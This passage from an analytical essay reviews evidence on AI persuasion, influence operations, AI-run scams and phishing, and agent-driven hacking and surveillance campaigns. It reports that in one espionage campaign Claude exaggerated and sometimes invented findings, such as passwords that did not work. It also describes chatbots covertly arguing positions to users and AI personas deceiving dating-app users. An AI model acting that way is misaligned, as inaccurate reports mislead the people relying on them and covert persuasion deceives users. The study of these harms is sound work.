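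Researchers could reduce these numbers by having each person attack several networks, which is more practical now that an agent can finish some challenges in under an hour. They would also need to publish quickly. RAND's chatbot trial came out on 28 May 2026, eight months after it began, and the follow-up with agents appeared four weeks later.

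## Are models more persuasive than people, and how cheap is it?

In text conversations with strangers, frontier models now change opinions more than champion debaters or professional fundraisers do, and each conversation costs a few cents. Most of the cost of using a persuasive chatbot is finding people who will keep reading. A hacking agent doesn't have this cost because it only needs a computer it can reach.

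### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or a model for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or a model. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

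The researchers tried hard to find good human persuaders. They held a four-round tournament for 1,154 ordinary people and invited back roughly the top tenth. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations.

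| Persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Champion debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

AI moved opinion by about 13 points, and the debaters had roughly two-thirds of that effect before coaching. Of the people who initially opposed the statement, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

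Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that the average hid a few exceptionally persuasive people. Of their 318 estimates for individual laypeople and debaters, the highest was 4 points below AI. These estimates are rough because most of the people held fewer than 30 conversations.

### Coaching the debaters and slowing down the AI

Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, read the AI's instructions, see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have said instead. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims per conversation. Their persuasiveness rose by only 1 point (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5), so the coaching may have had no effect. Compared only with the AI in the same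 round of the study, they trailed by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 points after it.

Restricting the AI's message length and speed made much more difference. The debaters averaged 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds to write each one, while the AI averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. When the AI had to write about 55 words per message and take about 92 seconds over each, it tied with the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6).

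At equal speed and length, the AI was about as persuasive as some of the world's best debaters, who had prepared for weeks. Its lead came from writing more, and nobody who wants to persuade people has a reason to slow it down. The experiment somewhat exaggerated the debaters' disadvantage, because the platform disabled copying and pasting and persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. A campaign worker with a file of prepared answers could send much more text than the debaters did.

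### Does the AI win by making more claims?

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI is more persuasive than people because it can make more factual claims in a conversation. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinion moved. Slowing the AI also lowered people's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by nearly 12 points each, and their ratings of how well it understood them by about 7.

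This is good evidence but not proof, because slowing the AI changed several things at once. Short, slow messages also give the reader time to think of objections. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, but the researchers never varied the number of claims while keeping length and speed fixed.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), did randomly vary the AI's instructions. It collected 76,977 responses to 19 models on 707 political issues. Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Several techniques from psychology did worse than the plain instruction, including framing arguments around the listener's moral values.

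The same instruction made some models less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Across all the experiments, about 81% of claims were accurate. The models did not seem to persuade people by lying, though. A model told to invent evidence made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

People in the 2026 experiments were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the listener's feeling that the persuader had made things up. So although false claims in themselves gain a propagandist little, there is also little disadvantage in not checking them.

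The 2025 study gives less support to the common fears that AI will tailor its arguments to each listener and that ever larger models will become irresistible. Giving models information about the listener added only 0.43 points on average and never as much as one point. Using ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training added about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but with different later training, were 3.5 points apart.

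Later training can also make small models more persuasive. The researchers had a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, write at least 12 replies each time, and used a second model to pick the one most likely to persuade. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching a 2024 version of GPT-4o. A small group could run a model of that size without any developer's permission. But the second model was a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, so the result doesn't show that a laptop and a free download are enough to get the same effect.

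*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) is the main evidence against the claims explanation. It reports two experiments, with 19,145 participants, that reused the 2025 study's instruction to rely on facts and found no overall benefit. The instruction seemed to help Claude Sonnet 4.5, which raised support for its side by 20 points with it and 17 without. GPT-5 did much worse with the instruction, raising support by 11 points instead of 20.

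Chen, Kalla and Le also had a model rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten persuasive techniques. Using sources and numbers had no clear link with how far people's views moved, while suggesting a concrete action had the strongest link. That link could run the other way, since a model may be more likely to suggest signing a petition once the listener already agrees. The model also rated how prominent the evidence was rather than counting claims. Even so, telling a model to use facts doesn't make every model more persuasive. Delivering many claims quickly is the best available explanation for why AI beat the debaters, but it may not explain why one model beats another.

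### Changing what people do

In the 2026 study's fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 human canvassers tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

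The ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could have been from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is more reliable, with an interval of 11.3 to 18.1. Canvassers usually work in person, so typing probably put them at a disadvantage. People may also give away a small bonus more readily than their own savings.

Factual claims explain AI's effect on opinions better than its effect on actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with AI increased signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in a second. The second experiment compared eight strategies. Giving facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but was the least effective at getting signatures, though it still increased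 signing by 16 points.

Across strategies and models, the researchers found no correlation between how much AI changed opinions and how many signatures it got. It changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the cause, but the signatures came mainly from existing supporters. Tests that measure only opinions will therefore miss AI's ability to get sympathisers to act.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

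A company that runs a popular chatbot already has an audience. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how far such a company could secretly shift opinion. They built their own chatbot and studied 3,160 American voters who had already used it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some participants had a version that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The rest had an ordinary version. At the end, some of those with the ordinary version also had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

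The covert version shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation shifted it by 21. The covert effect on that question can't be distinguished from zero (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7), though the effect on a scale combining three questions narrowly can. The 21 points are not comparable with the 13 in the debating study, because Velez and colleagues counted how many people ended up as supporters, while Hackenburg and colleagues averaged how far people moved along a scale.

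Many participants never saw the argument. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of basic income, so the researchers added suggested topics and an economic news story to the chatbot's home page. By the end, 40% had still seen no mention of it. Among people who did see the argument, views shifted about twice as much as the group average, but less than a fifth as much as after an open conversation. The argument was usually a few sentences in a discussion about something else.

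The tenfold gap may partly reflect timing, because Velez and colleagues measured opinion immediately after the open conversation but often days or weeks after the last covert argument. Among people whose chats had offered an opening for the subject in the final 24 hours, the estimated effect of receiving the covert argument was about two-fifths as large as the effect of the open conversation. The researchers chose this comparison afterwards, and the people in it may be unusual, so it is only weak evidence that the covert argument's effect fades with time.

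The covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They didn't use it any less during the study, but they were being paid to have at least ten conversations a week, whereas ordinary customers could have stopped using it.

The experiment concerns a company manipulating its own users, which few criminals or propagandists can do. Outsiders can argue as openly and at as much length as they like, but they must first find someone to argue with. Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, thinks AI is unlikely to have much effect on election results in the near future and worries more about a slow loss of trust in institutions.

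### Paid participants and people who can walk away

Nearly all of the large effects come from studies that paid people to take part. Payment doesn't fully explain why participants kept talking, because those in the 2025 study could stop after two exchanges and keep their basic fee, yet they stayed for seven on average. But they had signed up to do a task, unlike someone scrolling through social media.

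In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to recruit listeners through advertisements on Meta's platforms. One advertisement, which offered $1 for a conversation with a chatbot, reached 8,253 people, of whom 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. Those who responded also seemed less engaged than the paid survey participants.

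People may be harder to persuade when they are warned about it first. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, showed some of their 3,208 American participants a short warning that chatbots can be instructed to persuade and may present only one side. The warning cut the change in opinion by about half. In the 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, it made no difference whether the chatbot introduced itself as a human or an AI. Telling people that a chatbot may be trying to persuade them therefore seems to matter more than telling them it is an AI.

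Chatbots may be less persuasive about familiar candidates than about obscure policies. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. That is a large shift for such a short conversation, but well below the effects on policy questions.

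The effects also fade. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In their 2026 follow-up, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 by five to ten months after the conversations, and the human persuaders' effect, initially 7.3 points, was no longer detectable. People who had talked to the AI fundraiser were no more generous than the control group when they got another £1 about four and a half months later.

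How much this fading matters depends on the persuader's aim. A campaign that persuades people in the spring may have little effect left by an autumn election unless it contacts them again, while a scammer needs the effect to last only until the victim pays.

### What does it cost to persuade one person?

The cost depends on three numbers:

cost per person persuaded = (cost of getting a listener + cost of the conversation) ÷ share persuaded

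The share persuaded is the extra share of listeners who hold the desired view compared with a group that had no such conversation. As an illustration, suppose it costs $2 to recruit a listener and $0.05 to run the conversation, and 5% of listeners are persuaded. The cost is $2.05 ÷ 0.05 = $41 per person. These invented figures show what happens when one thing changes at a time:

| Illustrative case | Cost per person persuaded |
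|---|---|
| Starting point | $41 |
| The conversation is free | $40 |
| Recruiting a listener costs $1 instead of $2 | $21 |
| The chatbot persuades 10% instead of 5% | $20.50 |
| A human does the talking and persuades 2.5% | $267 |

The last row assumes that a person is about half as persuasive as AI, like the canvassers, and that a 14-minute conversation at $20 an hour costs $4.67. Replacing paid staff with a model therefore makes persuasion by conversation much cheaper. But once a conversation costs five cents, reducing that cost further saves almost nothing, so any other savings have to come from finding listeners more cheaply or persuading more of them.

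The 2025 study by Chen and colleagues provides real figures. In its first experiment, a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised support for a policy by about 13 percentage points immediately and 5 points five weeks later. A short film of a teacher arguing the same case did about as well. Chen and colleagues used the 5-point figure as the share persuaded and tried three ways of finding listeners:

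| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, people recruited through a survey website | $2.39 | $48 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement without payment | $3.68 | $74 |
| Video advertisement on YouTube | $0.05 | $100 |

*Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports almost the same range, $48 to $75, from the version later published in a journal. The figures suggest that chatbots are already cheaper than ordinary campaigning, but that conclusion depends on assumptions that favor the chatbot. Chen and colleagues assumed that a video would have only 1% of its experimental effect in the real world, where people look away or ignore it, and that the chatbot would keep 100%. The 1% was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked about the video, and the median was 14%.

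Using the median raises the video's effect from 0.05 to 0.7 percentage points and lowers its cost from $100 to about $7 per person. If the chatbots also keep only 14% of their effect, their cost rises to between about $340 and $530 per person. Chatbots cost 48 to 74 times as much as videos if both lose the same share of their effect, whatever that share is. If the chatbots kept their full effect, they would be cheaper only if videos kept less than about 2% of theirs.

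Treating chatbots and videos equally probably underrates the chatbots, because someone who answers a chatbot is paying attention, while a video may play with nobody watching. The right comparison is somewhere in between, and nobody has measured it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbots' effect.

Newer models do somewhat better against campaign videos. In the 2026 experiments by Chen, Kalla and Le, models raised support for an immigration policy by 20 points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. On the minimum wage, they moved opinion by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for a video from an earlier study. But even a chatbot twice as persuasive as a video would cost 24 to 37 times as much per person persuaded, if both lost the same share of their effect outside the experiment.

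The number of people available to listen also limits how many a campaign can persuade, however much it spends. The survey website had about 110,000 active American users, so persuading 5% of them would change 5,500 minds. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing the paid Meta advertisement to half of all American adults might persuade 57,000. A month of YouTube videos would reach 42 million people and persuade 21,000 of them on the 1% assumption, or 294,000 on the experts' median. All of these are changes of opinion about a policy, which may not change how people vote.

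The cost would fall much further for anyone who could find listeners almost for free, for instance by joining arguments on social media. At ten cents per listener, the illustrative cost would drop from $41 to $3, assuming strangers in the middle of an argument are as easy to persuade as people paid to listen.

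## Has cheaper persuasion changed propaganda and fraud?

AI has made propaganda cheaper to produce, but most of the campaigns that AI companies exposed in 2026 reached few real people. Fraudsters probably gain more, because they can make money from one person who believes them. At least one deceptive business already uses a model for most of its conversations.

Most of the evidence on propaganda comes from reports that OpenAI and Anthropic publish after banning accounts linked to influence operations, which are organised attempts to shape public opinion while hiding who is behind them. Both companies rate reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for material that stays in one community on one platform, to Category Six. The scale measures how far material spread, not whether it changed anyone's mind, so we can't tell from these reports whether the large shifts of opinion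 found in experiments also happen in real operations.

### What propagandists used ChatGPT for

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two campaigns from China. In one, operators posed as ordinary Americans and complained that data centres were raising electricity bills. They used ChatGPT to write comments, draw comic strips, polish their work reports and supply code for automating logins. They chose the themes, found real news stories to link to and planned how to keep their fake accounts from being detected themselves. The operators probably worked for a private company with provincial governments as clients. The other campaign used AI-written comments and cartoons to attack American tariffs and technology policy.

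Most of the posts drew little or no visible response, and OpenAI put the activity in Category One. OpenAI has an interest in the issue because it depends on data centres, but it acknowledges that the operators were exploiting concerns Americans already had.

In August OpenAI exposed a more elaborate project, the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank with an address in Israel. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), people in Russia used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting the institute's articles. They also used it to write replies to Substack users and German-language posts for a Telegram channel, and to make logos for a dozen such channels.

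ChatGPT did not write the articles themselves. OpenAI checked 36 of them and found that 34 were copied from work published elsewhere, some credited to the wrong authors. The site also listed well-known scholars as its experts. *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research organisation, reports that at least three were current or former experts at the Council and that none of them had heard of the institute. Typical posts got few views, though the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI rated the campaign at the low end of Category Three.

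The campaign with the widest reach relied on AI much less. In October OpenAI reported on "Dark Clark", a Russian operation aimed mainly at damaging Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators used ChatGPT mostly to write internal reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them using it to create campaign material. They did use it for some fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings.

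People did most of the remaining work. The operators ran a research organisation called the Social Research Center through an invented person, "Mia Clark". The centre recruited real employees in Latin America, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Much of what it published seemed to be these employees' own research, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). The operators also impersonated officials and tricked schools into holding events they could use as propaganda, according to *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026).

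OpenAI put Dark Clark in Category Five, making it the first operation at that level that the company has disrupted. Some of the evidence of success comes from the operators' own reports to their boss, which they had a reason to exaggerate. But some of the false claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials, which the operators could not have invented.

The campaigns with a smaller share of AI-generated content had greater reach, but this doesn't mean AI made the weaker campaigns fail. Dark Clark had staff on the ground and probably much more money, and an organisation with both has less need for a chatbot to write its material.

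### The same operators, with and without an audience

The Iranian operation in the October report, "Bogus Bylines", allows a better comparison, because one group of operators tried two methods. They used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which got few likes, views or replies. They also invented seven journalists and offered real publications articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran, using ChatGPT to improve long drafts and write the pitches.

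The articles did much better than the comments. Antoniuk reports that OpenAI found nearly 100 articles, published or republished by about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers, though that is not the number of people who read the articles.

This supports a long-standing objection from people who study propaganda, that a shortage of text was never what limited it. Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations at OpenAI, told reporters in 2024 that AI helped propagandists produce more material and translate it, but didn't solve their main problem, which was distributing it. Michigan Public (2024) quotes him as saying that anyone who can't put material in front of people "in a way that seems credible" will struggle.

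But the Iranian case also shows how AI can help with distribution. An editor who has never met a freelance writer judges them largely by the pitch and the draft, and a model can improve both. If the editor accepts the article, the propagandist gets the outlet's audience and some of its credibility. Nimmo's distinction between producing text and distributing it is less clear when good text persuades someone to distribute it.

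### Nine more campaigns

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes nine influence operations that used its model Claude. The report also covers hacking. Anthropic rated the reach of eight of the nine:

| Operation | Main channels | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Praise for a minister in Kenya | Fake accounts and local influencers on X | One |
| French advertising agency working for hire | About 70 fake news sites and more than 300 X accounts | Two |
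| Turkish company selling election manipulation in Malaysia | About 1,000 fake X accounts and a fake news site | Two |
| Iranian opposition group | Its own broadcasters and social media accounts | Two |
| Three Iranian state bodies | Messaging channels and social media | Three |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | Facebook, YouTube and TikTok videos | Three |
| Campaign directed from the United Arab Emirates | About 300 fake influencer accounts | Three |
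| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | FM radio, Telegram and local news outlets | Four |
| Staff and contractors of Russian state media | Established broadcasters and news sites | Not rated |

The French agency is the clearest example of how easy it has become to produce content. Its sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, often rewriting the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences. Most drew little visible response. In Bangladesh, one man used 29 Claude accounts and a program called "fake_news_3.py" to produce at least 1,500 headlines and 300 invented stories. Videos matching his material appeared on several channels, but Anthropic found no evidence that they reached a wider audience.

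Anthropic rated the Bangladeshi operation Category Three and the Malaysian one Category Two, although it found no wider audience for either. A one-category difference therefore may not mean much, especially between ratings from different companies.

The difference between the radio station and the fake accounts is more convincing. In the Central African Republic, a Russian speaker used Claude to turn talking points into scripts and posts, and a local station with a real audience broadcast the material every day. Claude also wrote job contracts and criteria for scoring the staff's articles. The operators scored the articles themselves, then asked Claude which employees to keep or fire. Anthropic links this operation to Politology, a Russian organisation that grew out of the Wagner mercenary group's propaganda work. OpenAI found signs that Dark Clark was connected to the same organisation.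 If both links are right, one organisation with local staff was behind the highest-rated operation in each company's report.

The reports could understate the reach of AI propaganda. Anthropic sees operations while people are still preparing them, so it shut some down before they could find an audience, and it can't track material that leaves its platform. The reports also miss anything done with open-weight models on private computers, and OpenAI notes that Chinese operators' strategy emphasises such models.

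The large shifts in opinion in the experiments came from conversations lasting several minutes, but most of these propagandists used AI for articles, comments and paperwork. Few of them tried a persuasive chatbot, so their poor results are weak evidence that such chatbots fail outside the laboratory.

The Iranian opposition group came closest. Its members copied an activist's Telegram account, had Claude learn his style from about 8,400 posts, and then used Claude to hold political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know they weren't talking to him. The group relied on the trust his contacts already had in him, a method fraudsters have long used.

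### Scams run by conversation

Fraudsters use AI much as propagandists do, to speed up what they were already doing. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) gives the example of a scam network apparently based in Cambodia. By February 2026 some scammers were also using a model to chat with their targets. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes romance scams, including one in which a fake dating agency combined an automated chatbot with prompts typed by hand.

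The dating-app business in Anthropic's September report was much larger. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 apps that it advertised as fully human, but about three-quarters of the profiles users saw were AI personas. Users paid for coins to keep matching and chatting. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 personas talked to at least 25,000 people, and Claude produced about 2.36 million messages.

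Writing one message every 30 seconds without a break, a person would need nearly 20,000 hours to write that many messages, which is the work of about 250 full-time employees over the same two weeks. The studio would surely not have hired that many people to chat with users who each spent only a little. So although the deception was old, AI probably made it possible to run a business at this scale.

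The studio could automate most of the chatting cheaply, but it still paid people to make live video calls and follow users on social media, which reassured users who suspected that the profiles were fake. A weaker model suggested replies for these workers. The apps also gave the studio an audience, because people download dating apps hoping that a stranger will talk to them.

Anthropic does not report how much money users lost, so the case is better evidence of scale than of harm. The case also shows why such businesses are hard to detect from their conversations alone. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion chatbot, and Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled, including some where users disclosed serious illness.

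### Do people fall for AI-written scams?

Experiments on phishing (tricking people into clicking a link or giving away a password) suggest that AI matches skilled people at a much lower cost. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sent emails to 101 participants. Of those who got a generic scam email, 12% clicked the link. The rate was 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails that AI researched and wrote on its own, and 56% for AI emails that a person had checked.

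The jump from 12% to 54% mostly reflects tailoring the email to its target, since human experts got the same result. With about 25 people in each group, however, the true click rate could be more than 25 percentage points above or below the experts' rate. Clicking a link is also only the first step towards losing money.

Click rates also depend heavily on the people and the emails. In a 2025 test that Heiding ran with Reuters, about 11% of 108 older volunteers clicked on links in emails written by chatbots. The test had no comparison group, so it can't show whether AI made the emails more effective.

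The difference in cost is much clearer. In *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models*, Hazell (2023) generated personalised emails for more than 600 British members of parliament at a fraction of a cent each, but did not send them. Heiding and colleagues estimate, from assumed costs and returns, that automation could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable when it targets large numbers of people.

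Longer scams resemble the persuasion experiments more closely. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports a small trial in which participants chatted for a week with both a person and an AI, without being told which was which. Afterwards, 46% complied with the AI's request and 18% with the person's. The request was harmless, and people may be more careful with their savings. The researchers also interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam operations, and estimate from those interviews that 87% of the labour is routine conversation that a model could take over.

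### What the fraud figures count

Official statistics can't yet show how much fraud AI has caused. The FBI's *Internet Crime Report* for 2025 records about a million complaints and nearly $21 billion in losses, up from $16.6 billion in 2024. About 22,000 of the complaints (2%) involved AI, with losses of roughly $890 million (4% of the total).

These figures come from victims' complaints, so they depend on what victims noticed and reported. A victim may realize afterwards that a relative's voice was cloned with AI, but will usually have no idea whether a model wrote a well-written email, and many victims never complain at all. The figures may also count some fraud that involved no AI, because a complaint about a fake "AI trading" scheme may mention AI even if the criminals used none. They probably miss more AI use than they wrongly include, because writing and translation are the most common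 uses of AI and the hardest for victims to detect.

The rise in total losses is also a poor measure of AI's effect. Losses were rising before capable chatbots existed, and they also depend on cryptocurrency prices, the number of criminals and how many victims report the crime.

### Why fraud may gain more than propaganda

A fraudster learns quickly whether a script works, because the victim either pays or doesn't. A fraudster who uses a model to write the messages can try many scripts and keep the one that earns the most. Propagandists seldom find out whether they changed anyone's mind, so they report what they can count. The Turkish company's software in Malaysia let its user set how many artificial views a politician should receive, and Dark Clark's operators used ChatGPT mostly for reports to their superior. Some of the savings from AI may therefore go toward making propaganda look successful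 to the people who fund it.

Fraud also happens in private, where nobody else can object, and it doesn't need a large audience. A gang that takes $2,000 from each of 50 people makes $100,000, while changing 50 minds achieves almost nothing for a propaganda campaign.

The savings from AI are largest when a scam needs a lot of conversation. To break even, the share of targets who pay must be at least:

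(cost of finding a target + cost of the conversation) ÷ amount taken from each victim

Suppose a scam takes $2,000 from each victim after 20 hours of chat. A worker paid $5 an hour costs $100 per target, and a model might cost $1. These figures are invented, but they show how much depends on the cost of finding people:

| Cost of finding a target | Share who must pay if a person chats | Share who must pay if a model chats |
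|---|---|---|
| $2 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 670 |
| $20 | 1 in 17 | 1 in 95 |

The model makes it worthwhile to approach people who are very unlikely to pay, but much of that advantage disappears when targets are expensive to find. The calculation also leaves out the cost of moving stolen money without getting caught, which a chatbot does little to reduce.

Nimmo's objection therefore applies to fraud too, but less strongly. Email addresses and phone numbers are cheap, and dating apps bring in people who want to talk. Trust is harder to get, which is why the dating studio still paid people to appear on video. But a scammer can also build trust through weeks of attentive messages, which a model can write at almost no cost. Propagandists could do the same with individual voters, but each persuaded voter would be worth far less to them than a victim's savings are to a scammer.

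## What can one person now do from a distance?

With AI agents, one person can now break into more than a dozen organisations in a single campaign, or write the software to monitor a whole country's mobile phones. But the largest cryptocurrency theft on record, in October 2026, took hackers linked to North Korea months to prepare, and nobody has shown that they needed AI of their own.

This kind of remote leverage is much older than AI. In 2000 a student in the Philippines released an email worm that infected millions of computers. A worm does the same thing everywhere, though, while an agent can adapt to each system it finds, which used to take a skilled person's time. Remote leverage now has four main parts:

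- software that acts on distant systems;
- many agents working in parallel for one operator;
- false identities, which let someone open accounts or take a remote job as somebody else;
- paid or deceived helpers, who do what a computer can't, such as receiving a parcel.

### An espionage campaign run mostly by agents

In September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using its agent Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirms a handful of successful break-ins.

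People chose the targets, built the software that divided the work among agents, and approved the most important steps. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that people had to make perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. It bases this estimate on the speed, number and pattern of the requests it saw, but gives no calculation. Anthropic first reported that the attack made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

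If people did only 10% to 20% of the work, the same team could in principle run five to ten times as many intrusions. Two examples in the report suggest an even larger gain. In one, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the results. In the other, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting data, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes. At those rates, one person could supervise roughly 18 to 30 agents at once.

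That is too optimistic, because Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, including passwords that didn't work. If checking added half an hour to a four-hour task that already needed ten minutes of review, one person could supervise only about six agents. The examples also leave out the time people spent building the system. This was a well-funded team that seems to have later passed its access on to other teams, so the case is only indirect evidence of what an individual could do.

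### Larger campaigns by smaller groups

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the hacking cases, agents carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. These are some of the hacking and surveillance cases:

| Operator | Number of people | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|
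| Suspected Russian state hackers | Not stated | More than 20 target organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe |
| Chinese-speaking espionage group | Several, including two undergraduates | About 50 target organisations |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | Several, apparently working separately | Data from about 200 customers of one software provider |
| Russian-speaking extortionist | Unclear | Attacks on about 30 AI companies in four days |
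| French-speaking political hacker | One | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets |
| Consultant to Mali's intelligence service | One | Surveillance software covering about 25 million SIM cards |

The software provider held data for many other organisations, so one break-in gave the attackers data from roughly 200 of them. In about 34 hours, the attackers also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies. Such tokens can let their holder into an account without a password. Anthropic reports that agents did nearly all of this work.

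Agents made the theft fast, but it had many victims because many organisations relied on the same provider. In a breach of another software company, the attacker took data from thousands of its customers, using Claude mainly to understand the company's systems and write tools. Anthropic warns against treating automation as a measure of harm, since a person directed every step in several of the most serious breaches.

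Agents also make smaller victims worth attacking. Shao (2026), in *Anthropic report says AI agents could make more companies worth hacking*, points out that hackers used to concentrate on valuable targets because each attack took a lot of effort. Suppose an attack costs $10,000 in labour and succeeds one time in ten. It is profitable only if a success brings in more than $100,000. If agents cut the cost to $500, that threshold falls to $5,000.

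In the Malian case, a consultant used Claude in place of a team of engineers to build a system that collects calls and messages from all three of the country's mobile networks and can write a dossier on any phone number. One person could write the software, but connecting it to the networks took a government, not a break-in. Anthropic banned the account, but this did not stop the system, which runs on local computers with other AI models.

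In another surveillance case, a Chinese operator who spoke no Arabic used Claude to try to recruit informants in Syria, over several days of conversation in the local dialect. Anthropic also describes a Chinese intelligence unit that has shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office, which uses AI to produce thousands of investigations a month.

### Do lone operators now match states?

Press coverage treated this as the September report's main finding. Riley (2026) puts it in the headline, *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns*, and CyberScoop's headline, *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, is only slightly more cautious. Anthropic itself writes, in nearly as strong terms, that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state operations and individuals.

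Anthropic's own investigators judged that these campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. They could see what the attackers asked Claude to do, a level of detail few outsiders ever get. But they based this judgement on experience, because nobody ran the same campaigns without AI. They also picked the cases for being notable and new, and say the cases are not typical.

The French-speaking hacker is the best evidence for the claim. In the spring of 2026, this one person attacked European political parties, news organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers. The hacker stole about 140,000 records from one campaign platform, including people's political opinions, and built a search engine that combined the stolen data with tens of millions of rows from older leaks to look up a political movement's supporters by name. Few individuals could have done all this in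 a few months without help.

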